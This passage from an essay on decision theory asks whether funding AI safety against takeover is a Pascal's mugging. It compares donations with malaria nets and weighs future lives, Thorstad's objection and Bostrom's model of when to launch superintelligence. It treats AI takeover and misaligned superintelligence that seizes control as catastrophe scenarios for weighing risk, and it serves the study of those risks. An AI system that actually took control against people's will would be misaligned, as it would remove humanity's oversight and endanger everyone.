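The risk in the AI row is the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction. Removing 1 percent of a 1 in 1,000 risk lowers it by 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is 1/100,000 of the $1 billion budget, so her donation lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, she saves 0.82 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if she buys nets. Option A beats Option B by the same factor of about three.

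Kosonen takes both AI inputs from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The 1 in 1,000 risk is deliberately low, slightly below even the 0.12 percent estimated by the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics. The assumption that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk is much less secure, because Kosonen offers it only as plausible. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* objects that most analyses take for granted that people can reduce the risk by at least 1 percent. It argues that the economic incentives to keep making AI more capable are enormous, and that a solution would have to be acceptable to every major government and technology company.

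For a takeover that kills everyone, Option B's value depends on both inputs:

| Baseline risk | Share of it that $1 billion removes | Change in probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| 10% | 0.03% | 3 in 100,000 | 246,000 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |

If the baseline is 10 percent, the fund should prefer Option B when $1 billion would remove more than about 0.03 percent of the risk. But it should not assume that the 1 percent figure used for a low baseline also holds for a high one. A person who thinks takeover is likely because safe AI is extremely hard to build should also expect each billion dollars to remove a smaller share of the risk.

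Gowers makes a similar calculation about the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he advises and which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, as in the table's second row. Removing 0.1 percent of a 10 percent risk would save only 820,000. Gowers does not argue that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, and he reports that Tsimerman expects far more from an international treaty to slow AI development, especially in the short term.

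Estimates for careers are no more reliable. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a career's effect in microdooms, each of which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, an extra person who spends a career on AI safety averts 49 microdooms. This is almost five times what Kosonen's figures imply for $1 billion, largely because the model assumes a baseline risk of over 20 percent. A second model assumes that 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and divides that reduction by 350 to get an average of 286 microdooms per worker. It therefore provides no evidence that the workers have lowered the risk. The post describes both models as extremely naive.

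### Acting on one-in-a-million chances

Spending $1 billion might change the probability of AI takeover by only 1 in 100,000, but people take precautions that are even less likely to matter. Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives aviation as an example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Airliners can nevertheless fly on their remaining engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and crews plan before each take-off for an engine failure during the climb. A pilot who skipped the rehearsal would probably cope if an engine did fail, so the rehearsal lowers the chance of a crash on any one flight by much less than one in a million, yet most people consider it admirable.

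Building inspectors also guard against rare disasters. A given structure suffers a major collapse perhaps once in a million years of use, and one careless inspection rarely causes a collapse. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. He accepts that some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth, but people still have to compare the costs and benefits to find out.

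The pilot and the inspector make a very small difference to a risk that is already small, so these examples answer doubts about both the probability of making a difference and the baseline. But airlines run millions of flights a year, so a precaution that saves one flight in 10 million will eventually save a plane. Investigators can also compare accident rates before and after a change, which nobody can do for takeovers. Asteroid defence is a closer analogy, though astronomers can at least use the record of past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

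Lewis defends only probabilities of one in a million or more. He thinks that a chance of one in 100 is definitely not Pascalian, while one in 10 billion reasonably is. One in 10 billion is also how much Shivani's $10,000 would change the risk. The effect of the $1 billion programme is therefore well above his threshold, although the effect of each of the 100,000 donations that could pay for it is far below.

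Lewis recognises the difficulty and illustrates it with a pedestrian. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. For someone who does it once a day for 50 years, the risk adds up to about 14 percent. Dismissing each crossing as too safe to worry about would therefore mean taking a total risk that few people would accept. He suggests a looser standard, under which a chance is not Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the action.

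### The No Difference Argument

Shivani might still insist on judging her own donation alone. Kosonen sets out this reasoning as the No Difference Argument, according to which one person's chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe happens is so small that she should ignore it. AI might cause a catastrophe whatever Shivani does, it might cause none whatever she does, or her donation might determine whether it causes one. The chance of the third case is one in 10 billion. If she treats that chance as zero, as some decision rules recommend, giving to AI safety achieves nothing in the other two cases, while the nets save lives in both. She should therefore buy nets even if preventing a catastrophe would save a trillion times as many lives.

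Kosonen replies with a case in which everyone reasons this way. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 10 million separate defence systems could each fire at it, at a small cost and with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of hitting it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one hits is more than 99 percent. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in a million, none of them will pay to fire, and the asteroid will almost certainly strike.

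To avoid this, people who ignore small probabilities would have to consider whether everyone facing the choice together has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Kosonen calls this principle Collective Difference-Making. Donors who together gave $1 billion to AI safety would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. She considers that large enough to count, although the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon would have ignored anything below 1 in 10,000. She concludes that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not the principle is correct. If it is correct, Shivani should not ignore her small chance of making a difference. If it is wrong, ignoring small probabilities leads to disaster in the asteroid case, so Shivani should not ignore them.

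The principle does not support paying the mugger. The chances would not add up however many people he approached, because he either has magical powers or does not. The asteroid defences, by contrast, succeed or fail separately. Donations to AI safety fall in between, since they would all fail together if no amount of research could make advanced AI safe. More donors can raise the total chance of success only up to the probability that the work can succeed at all.

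Kosonen made the argument again in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). A reader commenting on an online *Summary* of the paper objected that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has no reason to count collective probabilities. Shivani can decide whether to give her $10,000, but not what the other donors do, so the probability that they all succeed together is not a feature of any option she has.

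Kosonen discusses several possible answers. A rule-consequentialist follows the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, and those rules would presumably tell the operators to fire. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what a person should expect to happen, given that she chose it. If Shivani gives, that is some evidence that people who think like her will give too. The commenter doubted both answers, because nobody chooses which rules everyone else follows, and the evidence from Shivani's choice would probably matter enough only if she counted similar people across a vast multiverse. Kosonen admits further problems, including that Shivani cannot know how many other people face such choices, or whether to count children, animals or aliens among them.

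The objection to collective probabilities is good, but it does not save the No Difference Argument. A consequentialist who maximises expected value does not need collective probabilities, because she never rounds her own chance of making a difference down to zero. She values Shivani's donation at 0.82 lives and 100,000 such donations at 82,000 lives. Only someone who ignores small probabilities has to explain why one donation is worth nothing when all of them together are worth so much.

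### The comparison with voting

Voters face the same problem. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 in N and 10 in N in an election with N voters, depending on how close the election is. Suppose that 10 million people vote, the chance is 1 in 10 million, and a victory for the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of them. The expected benefit of a vote is then only a hundredth of a cent to the person casting it but $1,000 to everyone combined, so a voter who cares about everyone has easily enough reason to go to the polling station. If the country were twice as large, the chance of deciding the election would halve, but twice as many people would benefit, so the vote would be worth the same. People who ignored chances below one in a million would therefore vote in small elections and stay at home for large ones, even though the expected benefit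 is equal.

A voter knows more than Shivani does about how much one action changes the outcome. Polls and past results show roughly how close an election is, and the votes together are certain to decide it, whereas donations to AI safety could all fail to reduce the risk.

Some philosophers think the chance of being decisive is not the main reason to vote. In Julia Nefsky's account, which Kosonen discusses, a vote can help elect a candidate without deciding the election, as long as the result is still open and the candidate needs more votes. Kosonen suggests that Shivani could help prevent a catastrophe in the same sense. It is unclear whether Nefsky would accept this extension, because she has set aside cases like the asteroid, in which each person has a small chance of success regardless of what others do.

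### A short test for Pascalian arguments

To test whether an argument for preventing a takeover is Pascalian, a person can first check the net change in risk from the proposed action. Option B's change of 1 in 100,000 is above Lewis's threshold of one in a million. A change below that threshold is not automatically Pascalian, since a vote in an electorate of 100 million can have a smaller chance of changing the result, and the estimate of that chance can still rest on good evidence.

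The next step is to check whether any evidence supports the estimated size of the change. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with precedents such as corporations and human intelligence, and estimated a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that it would cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas Groff concludes that the risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. But these figures are for the baseline risk, not the change, and the baseline in Thornley's example of the stranger was 50 percent. The fund needs evidence about what its money would do, such as trials showing that a safety method works on systems more capable than those it was designed for. Option B has the weakest support, because its figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk.

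It also helps to replace the payoff with a much smaller one and check whether the conclusion still holds. If Bostrom's mugger promised Pascal only one more lifetime of about 30,000 happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of it would be worth far less than a second of happiness. Some arguments for AI safety similarly depend on septillions of future people. The probability that so many people will ever live is small, and it gets smaller as the risk of extinction rises.

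Kosonen's case requires a much smaller future population. Shivani's donation to AI safety would save as many lives in expectation as the nets if a catastrophe meant the loss of 25 billion lives, about three times the present population. If the baseline risk were 10 percent and $1 billion still removed 1 percent of it, her $10,000 would save 82 people in expectation, counting only those alive today. That is about 33 times as many as the nets would save, so she would still choose AI safety even if a takeover killed only one person in 30.

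## Valuing the outcomes for and against acting

Option B lowers the probability of a deadly takeover by 1 in 100,000, so it matches the 250,000 lives that Option A is certain to save only if preventing the takeover would save 25 billion lives. Only 8.2 billion people are alive today. The fund therefore has to decide whether to count people who do not exist yet, and estimate how many there might be. It also has to consider what people would lose if efforts to prevent a takeover delayed the benefits of advanced AI.

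### Who counts

A person-affecting perspective considers only people who already exist (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), while an impersonal perspective also considers everyone who might exist later. The fund could also take a middle position and count people born over the next century or two. The table assumes 130 million births a year, roughly today's rate.

| Who counts | Lives lost in the takeover | Expected lives Option B saves | Better option |
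|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 82,000 | A |
| Also anyone born in the next 100 years | 21.2 billion | 212,000 | A |
| Also anyone born in the next 200 years | 34.2 billion | 342,000 | B |
| All possible future people on Earth | 10 quadrillion | 100 billion | B |

The fund would prefer Option B if it counted births over more than about 130 years. Instead of using a cut-off, it could give each birth less weight for every year it lies in the future. It would then prefer Option B if the reduction was less than about 0.8 percent a year.

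People who count only the living can point out that nobody is worse off for never having existed. But one commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects that practically any politician would call it extremely catastrophic if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if everyone still lived happily and no one died sooner. Another commenter doubts that most people care so much about posterity, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction "uniquely bad" when asked the question in its simplest form.

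The middle position is harder to defend in principle, because a person born in 2230 seems to matter as much as one born in 2150. Its defenders usually appeal to uncertainty. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, for example, argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences. That is a good reason to ignore most guesses about how a policy will affect the twenty-fourth century, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because we can easily predict that it would leave no humans alive then.

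The table also assumes that Option A has no lasting effect on the size of the population. If the 250,000 people it saves had as many descendants each as everyone else, Option A's total would grow at the same rate as Option B's and stay higher over any period. That probably wouldn't hold over several generations, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Still, a fund that counts descendants when valuing extinction prevention should at least consider them when valuing malaria prevention.

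### Ten quadrillion future lives

The 10 quadrillion (10^16) in the last row assumes that the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) that the stakes are so large that even very small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom described this as at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives.

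With these stakes, Option B saves 400,000 times as many lives in expectation as Option A. The two would be equal if the $1 billion lowered the risk by only 1 in 40 billion, which is below the 1 in 10 billion that Gregory Lewis considers reasonably Pascalian. A donor with $4,000, enough to save one life for certain, would do as well in expectation by lowering the risk by 1 in 10 quadrillion, the probability Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. If all possible future people count equally, the fund needs hardly any evidence that its money will achieve anything, which makes the comparison with Pascal much fairer.

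In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's calculation literally as a guide to policy. He recalls this in *Full speed ahead!*, where he also attacks Bostrom's more recent work for the opposite fault of leaving future people out.

Counting future people also makes it less important whether anyone survives the takeover. Suppose AI systems took control without killing anybody, but everyone from then on had a life half as good as it would otherwise have been. A fund that counted only deaths among the living would count no loss. If it instead counted the quality of all future lives, the loss would be equivalent to 5 quadrillion lives, and Option B would still be much better. The severity of a takeover can therefore decide the choice for a fund that cares about the living, but it barely affects the choice for one that cares about the next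 billion years.

### Balfour's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour uses the same figure of 10 quadrillion lives in a story where one of Pascal's descendants is persuaded to give up the price of a beer. This modern Pascal maximises expected utility, with no upper limit, and cares equally about everyone, whenever they live. A stranger in a pub shows him published estimates of how many people could live in the future, then tells him that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a billion.

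The stranger says that the brewery behind Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, the brewery can finish the only vaccine that will work in time. Assuming the plague is real, Pascal gives this part of the story a probability of one in a million. The chance that the pint saves humanity is therefore one in a quadrillion, and with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, buying the pint saves 10 lives in expectation.

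Pascal objects that humanity might still go extinct later. He puts the chance of that at 99 percent, which cuts the pint's value to a hundredth of what it was, or a tenth of a life. The mugger counts 20,000 days in a life and tells him the pint is still worth 200 of them, so Pascal buys the drink. A tenth of a life would actually be 2,000 days.

In this version, unlike Bostrom's, Pascal already knows that 10 quadrillion lives are at stake when he names his probabilities, and the mugger never raises the offer. The probabilities are the weak point. One in a billion and one in a million are round numbers that Pascal makes up to express disbelief, and he has no evidence that would distinguish one in a quadrillion from one in a septillion. At one in a septillion, the pint would be worth a hundred-millionth of a life.

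The mugger's final point is more troubling. If a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else, Pascal must consider it in everything he does. For example, driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story in favour of that shop. Its packaging is a calming blue, while its rival's is an aggressive orange, so a future leader who shops at the blue one might be less likely to make a rash decision.

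Pascal hopes that such stories cancel out, so that he can shop wherever he likes. The mugger replies, as Yudkowsky did, that they would have to cancel exactly. The mugger is right, but Pascal has no idea which way the difference goes, so he cannot use the calculation to decide where to shop. The case for AI safety work is stronger than the case for the blue packaging only to the extent that somebody can explain and test how the work would reduce the risk.

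### Extinction in later centuries

Pascal's point about later extinction is stronger than he realises. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed it into an objection to astronomical stakes in general. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the probability of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

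V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 10 percent, the future is worth nine centuries, however long the Earth stays habitable.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, and v + v(1 − r)/r comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

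f × r × v/r = f × v.

The r cancels because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that prevention protects is also shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century.

In the running example, suppose that a century contains 10 billion lives and r is 10 percent. Option B then removes 1/10,000 of this century's risk, which is worth 1/10,000 of a century, or 1 million lives. That is 1/100,000 of the 100 billion in the table, but four times the value of Option A. The fund would prefer Option A only if the risk of extinction were above 40 percent in every century. Thorstad's argument therefore undermines the claim that the stakes are astronomical, but Option B can still be the better choice.

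The argument is much more damaging to Balfour's mugger. Pascal assumed a 1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, which would require an average extinction risk of only about 1 in 2 million per century. If the risk is instead 10 percent per century, with a billion lives in each, the future is worth 10 billion lives and the pint saves one hundred-thousandth of a life in expectation, which is worth about four cents if saving a life costs $4,000.

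A common reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall sharply once it ends. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity already has the technology to destroy itself but is still too poor to spend much on protection. If so, faster economic growth might raise the risk in the short term but get people through the dangerous period sooner.

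If the risk fell after this century to r₂ and stayed there, surviving this century would be worth v/r₂. If v is 10 billion lives per century, an r₂ of 1 in 1,000 gives 10 trillion lives, and an r₂ of 1 in a million gives the full 10 quadrillion. The length of the dangerous period matters much less, because even if the 10 percent risk per century continued for nine more centuries, humanity would still have a 39 percent chance of surviving them.

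An extinction risk of 1 in a million per century is optimistic, and nobody has evidence that the risk will ever be so low. But even if the fund gave this future only a 1 percent chance and ignored all others, Option B would still save a billion lives in expectation. Thorstad's result therefore limits the stakes only for someone who is nearly certain that the risk will stay high. For everyone else, an optimistic and rather unlikely future supplies almost all the expected value, which is uncomfortably similar to the mugging.

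### The many-gods objection

One reason to hope for such a safe future is that advanced AI might help people avoid wars and defend against new diseases. Anyone who gives this reason has to admit that future generations might also lose a great deal if nobody builds advanced AI.

Critics of Pascal made a similar point, known as the many-gods objection. Pascal considered only one God, but another god might reward only its own followers and punish Christians forever. Wagering for Pascal's God could then bring an infinite loss as well as an infinite gain. Unless there is some reason to think one god more likely than another, the wager can't be used to choose between them.

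Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), applied Pascal's wager to AI. He began with the case against building AI at all. If AI destroyed humanity, the loss would perhaps be infinite, and any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. "Plausible" is meant to exclude cases like the 2008 lawsuit against the physics laboratory CERN, in which the chemist Otto Rössler warned that a new particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben thought that the risk from AI, unlike the risk from the collider, could count as plausible.

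Leben then added a second catastrophe that he also thought plausible, in which humanity goes extinct from some other threat because it did not build the AI it needed to survive. Since both choices now risk an infinite loss, he argued that the losses cancel and leave only the finite benefits to compare. The benefits of AI include an end to poverty and disease, so he concluded that people should build it.

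The infinities do not cancel in the way Leben's argument requires. Both choices have an expected utility of minus infinity, as with the proposed ban on recombinant DNA research, and a finite benefit cannot break the tie. If the loss is finite, the two catastrophes cancel only when they are equally likely. If building AI carries a 10 percent chance of extinction and never building it carries a 2 percent chance, building it leads to 656 million more expected deaths, counting only people alive now, and its benefits would have to outweigh those deaths.

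Leben also considered only two options, building AI and never building it. People could instead build it later, after making it safer, and would then face the second catastrophe only during the delay. A fair version of the opposing wager has to use finite losses and allow for waiting, as Bostrom's 2026 paper does.

### Bostrom's wager on a longer life

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Considering only existing people, he asks how large a risk of everyone dying would be worth taking to get these treatments.

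He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they lived. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, and the alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

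which means that x must be below about 97 percent. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33 percent. A better quality of life raises both limits. If life after the launch were twice as good, they would be 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

These limits assume that a successful launch is certain to deliver the longer lives. But a superintelligence might do what people want and still fail to stop ageing, or governments and companies might keep the treatments from most people. Suppose instead that if a launch kills nobody, it has some chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves people with the 40 they had.

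| Chance of the long lives, if nobody dies at launch | Average life expectancy if nobody dies | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 50% | 720 years | 94% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41 years | 3% |

The limit stays high until the long lives become quite unlikely. Someone who thought they had a 10 percent chance of happening should accept any probability of extinction in the 1 to 50 percent range suggested earlier for takeover. If the chance of long lives is only 1 percent, the reasoning starts to look Pascalian, because a person would accept a one in five chance that everyone dies in exchange for a less than one in 100 chance of living for 1,400 years.

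The result depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year. On that assumption, a coin toss between dying now and doubling one's remaining years is as good as not tossing. Bostrom accepts that few people would take that bet, and his later models give each additional year less weight as a life gets longer.

These calculations use the probability of extinction, not of takeover. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence, which does not share people's aims, could be even higher, possibly 100 percent, because it might not kill everyone. But misaligned superintelligence would raise life expectancy only if the survivors also received the medical benefits, which systems that had taken control against people's will might not provide. Counting only years of life also leaves out any harm from living permanently under such systems.

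### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching favours a launch, because it rules out waiting for a safer one. Bostrom's timing model allows people to wait. They have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterwards. The probability that the launch kills everyone begins at p and shrinks by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and s is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time to wait is

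t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once gives the highest life expectancy.

Suppose the risk of a disastrous launch begins at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers that risk by about 2 percentage points. But people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year, and in the 80 percent of cases where the launch would have succeeded, those who die miss the longer life. Waiting therefore also lowers their chance of a longer life by about 2 percentage points, and the best delay is only eight months.

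| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, an error that a commenter found by rebuilding the model.) The longest delays occur when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A long wait adds little if safety hardly improves, or if it improves so fast that people soon have most of the benefit.

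The recommended delay can change greatly with the assumptions. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent annually, a 50 percent risk that shrinks by 1 percent a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching immediately. If the risk is 50 percent and never shrinks, the best choice becomes never to launch. Making life after the launch twice as good reverses both results. These results are a weak basis for choosing a date, but they show which disagreements matter.

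Bostrom's more detailed models separate development time from any pause before people use the technology widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, where developers need five years to build the system and the risk begins at 50 percent, the best pause after development is about 16 months. If they could also speed up development, they should skip most of the five years and pause once the system exists.

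He also models a decision-maker who does not know the initial risk and learns about it from imperfect safety tests. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This plan works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Limits and objections

Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, along with possibilities he considers too strange for the paper, such as the moral status of digital minds. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempted pause might move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A temporary ban might also become permanent. But an effective treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful.

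Häggström is not satisfied with these qualifications. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations out until later work, because a disaster might happen before that work appears. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000.

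Bostrom considers that people care about one another. Old people might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might accept an earlier launch for the sake of their parents, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today. If any of them want humanity to continue, the model leaves out that preference.

One commenter on the paper tested how much such a preference would matter. With a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best launch date for existing people is eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, until the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, and still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. Even people who cared only slightly about future generations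 would therefore reject the early launch.

If people cared only about humanity's survival, they would wait longer still. Damon Binder's 2021 post *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the risk that some other catastrophe happens first. Suppose other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful launch removes that danger. If the launch risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years. Binder found that it could still be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warned that larger risks would be rational for selfish actors, so sharing safety techniques with them might encourage them to launch too early.

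Another objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the 97 percent limit equates a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it, because it leaves survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though he thinks it deserves some weight among other moral views.

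Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A single launch would decide the matter for everyone, including people who would rather have their 40 years, and they could not refuse it the way a patient can refuse surgery. I don't think a calculation of average life expectancy should settle this question, because the average doesn't show who wants to take the risk.

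For the fund, Bostrom's argument matters only if Option B would delay superintelligence. Safety research that causes no delay does not sacrifice the medical benefits, and might even allow an earlier launch. Suppose, though, the fund spends its $1 billion campaigning for a pause, and superintelligence would have prevented all 170,000 daily deaths as soon as it arrived. Option B would then justify a delay of about 12 hours if only living people count (82,000 expected lives), or about 1,600 years if all 10 quadrillion possible people count (100 billion expected lives).

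## Correcting for unreliable estimates

Every input to the fund's calculation is rough, and the 1 in 100,000 for Option B is among the roughest. Trusting a rough figure less can mean adjusting it up or down. Allowing for mistakes raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe that was argued to be almost impossible, but lowers the estimated benefit of a donation that was claimed to do an enormous amount of good.

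### When a safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. A reader who wants the overall probability also has to consider what happens if the reasoning is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

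P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. It would hardly change if the argument had put the risk at one in a trillion, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

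Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. An estimate can also be wrong despite correct arithmetic if the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

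The paper's main example is the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in the United States, would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its evidence was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visibly destroying the stars. But the analysis had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

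The safety case had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The collider's operators were right that it was safe, but they had relied on a flawed argument when they started it.

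The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Ord and colleagues asked how low the probability of disaster had to be for the experiment to cause no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, it had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

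I find this last step the least convincing. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most surprises in physics do not destroy planets, so a figure below 0.15 percent may be reasonable. The physicists also had three arguments for safety. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, so black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

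One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. A collider is different because physicists had described ways it might cause a disaster.

The formula changes estimates of AI takeover less, because few people put the probability near one in a billion. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 percent chance that their reasoning about AI is flawed, and that if it is, the probability of takeover is 5 percent. An initial estimate of 0.01 percent should rise to about 0.5 percent, while an estimate of 10 percent should fall only to 9.5 percent and one of 99.9 percent to about 90 percent.

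If the argument for Option B's 1-in-100,000 estimate is wrong, the $1 billion might do more good than the fund expects, but it might also do nothing or increase the risk. So although allowing for mistakes raises the estimate of a tiny risk, the fund cannot assume that it will make Option B look better.

### Shrinking estimates that look too good

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually get less than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the chosen option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. For example, if ten options are all worth nothing, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option will seem to be worth about 1.5 on average.

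In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell describes a way to correct for unreliable estimates. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores only 3.78, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Karnofsky wanted donors to similarly combine each estimate of an action's value with a prior, which is the value they would expect from such an action before seeing the estimate.

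If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²),

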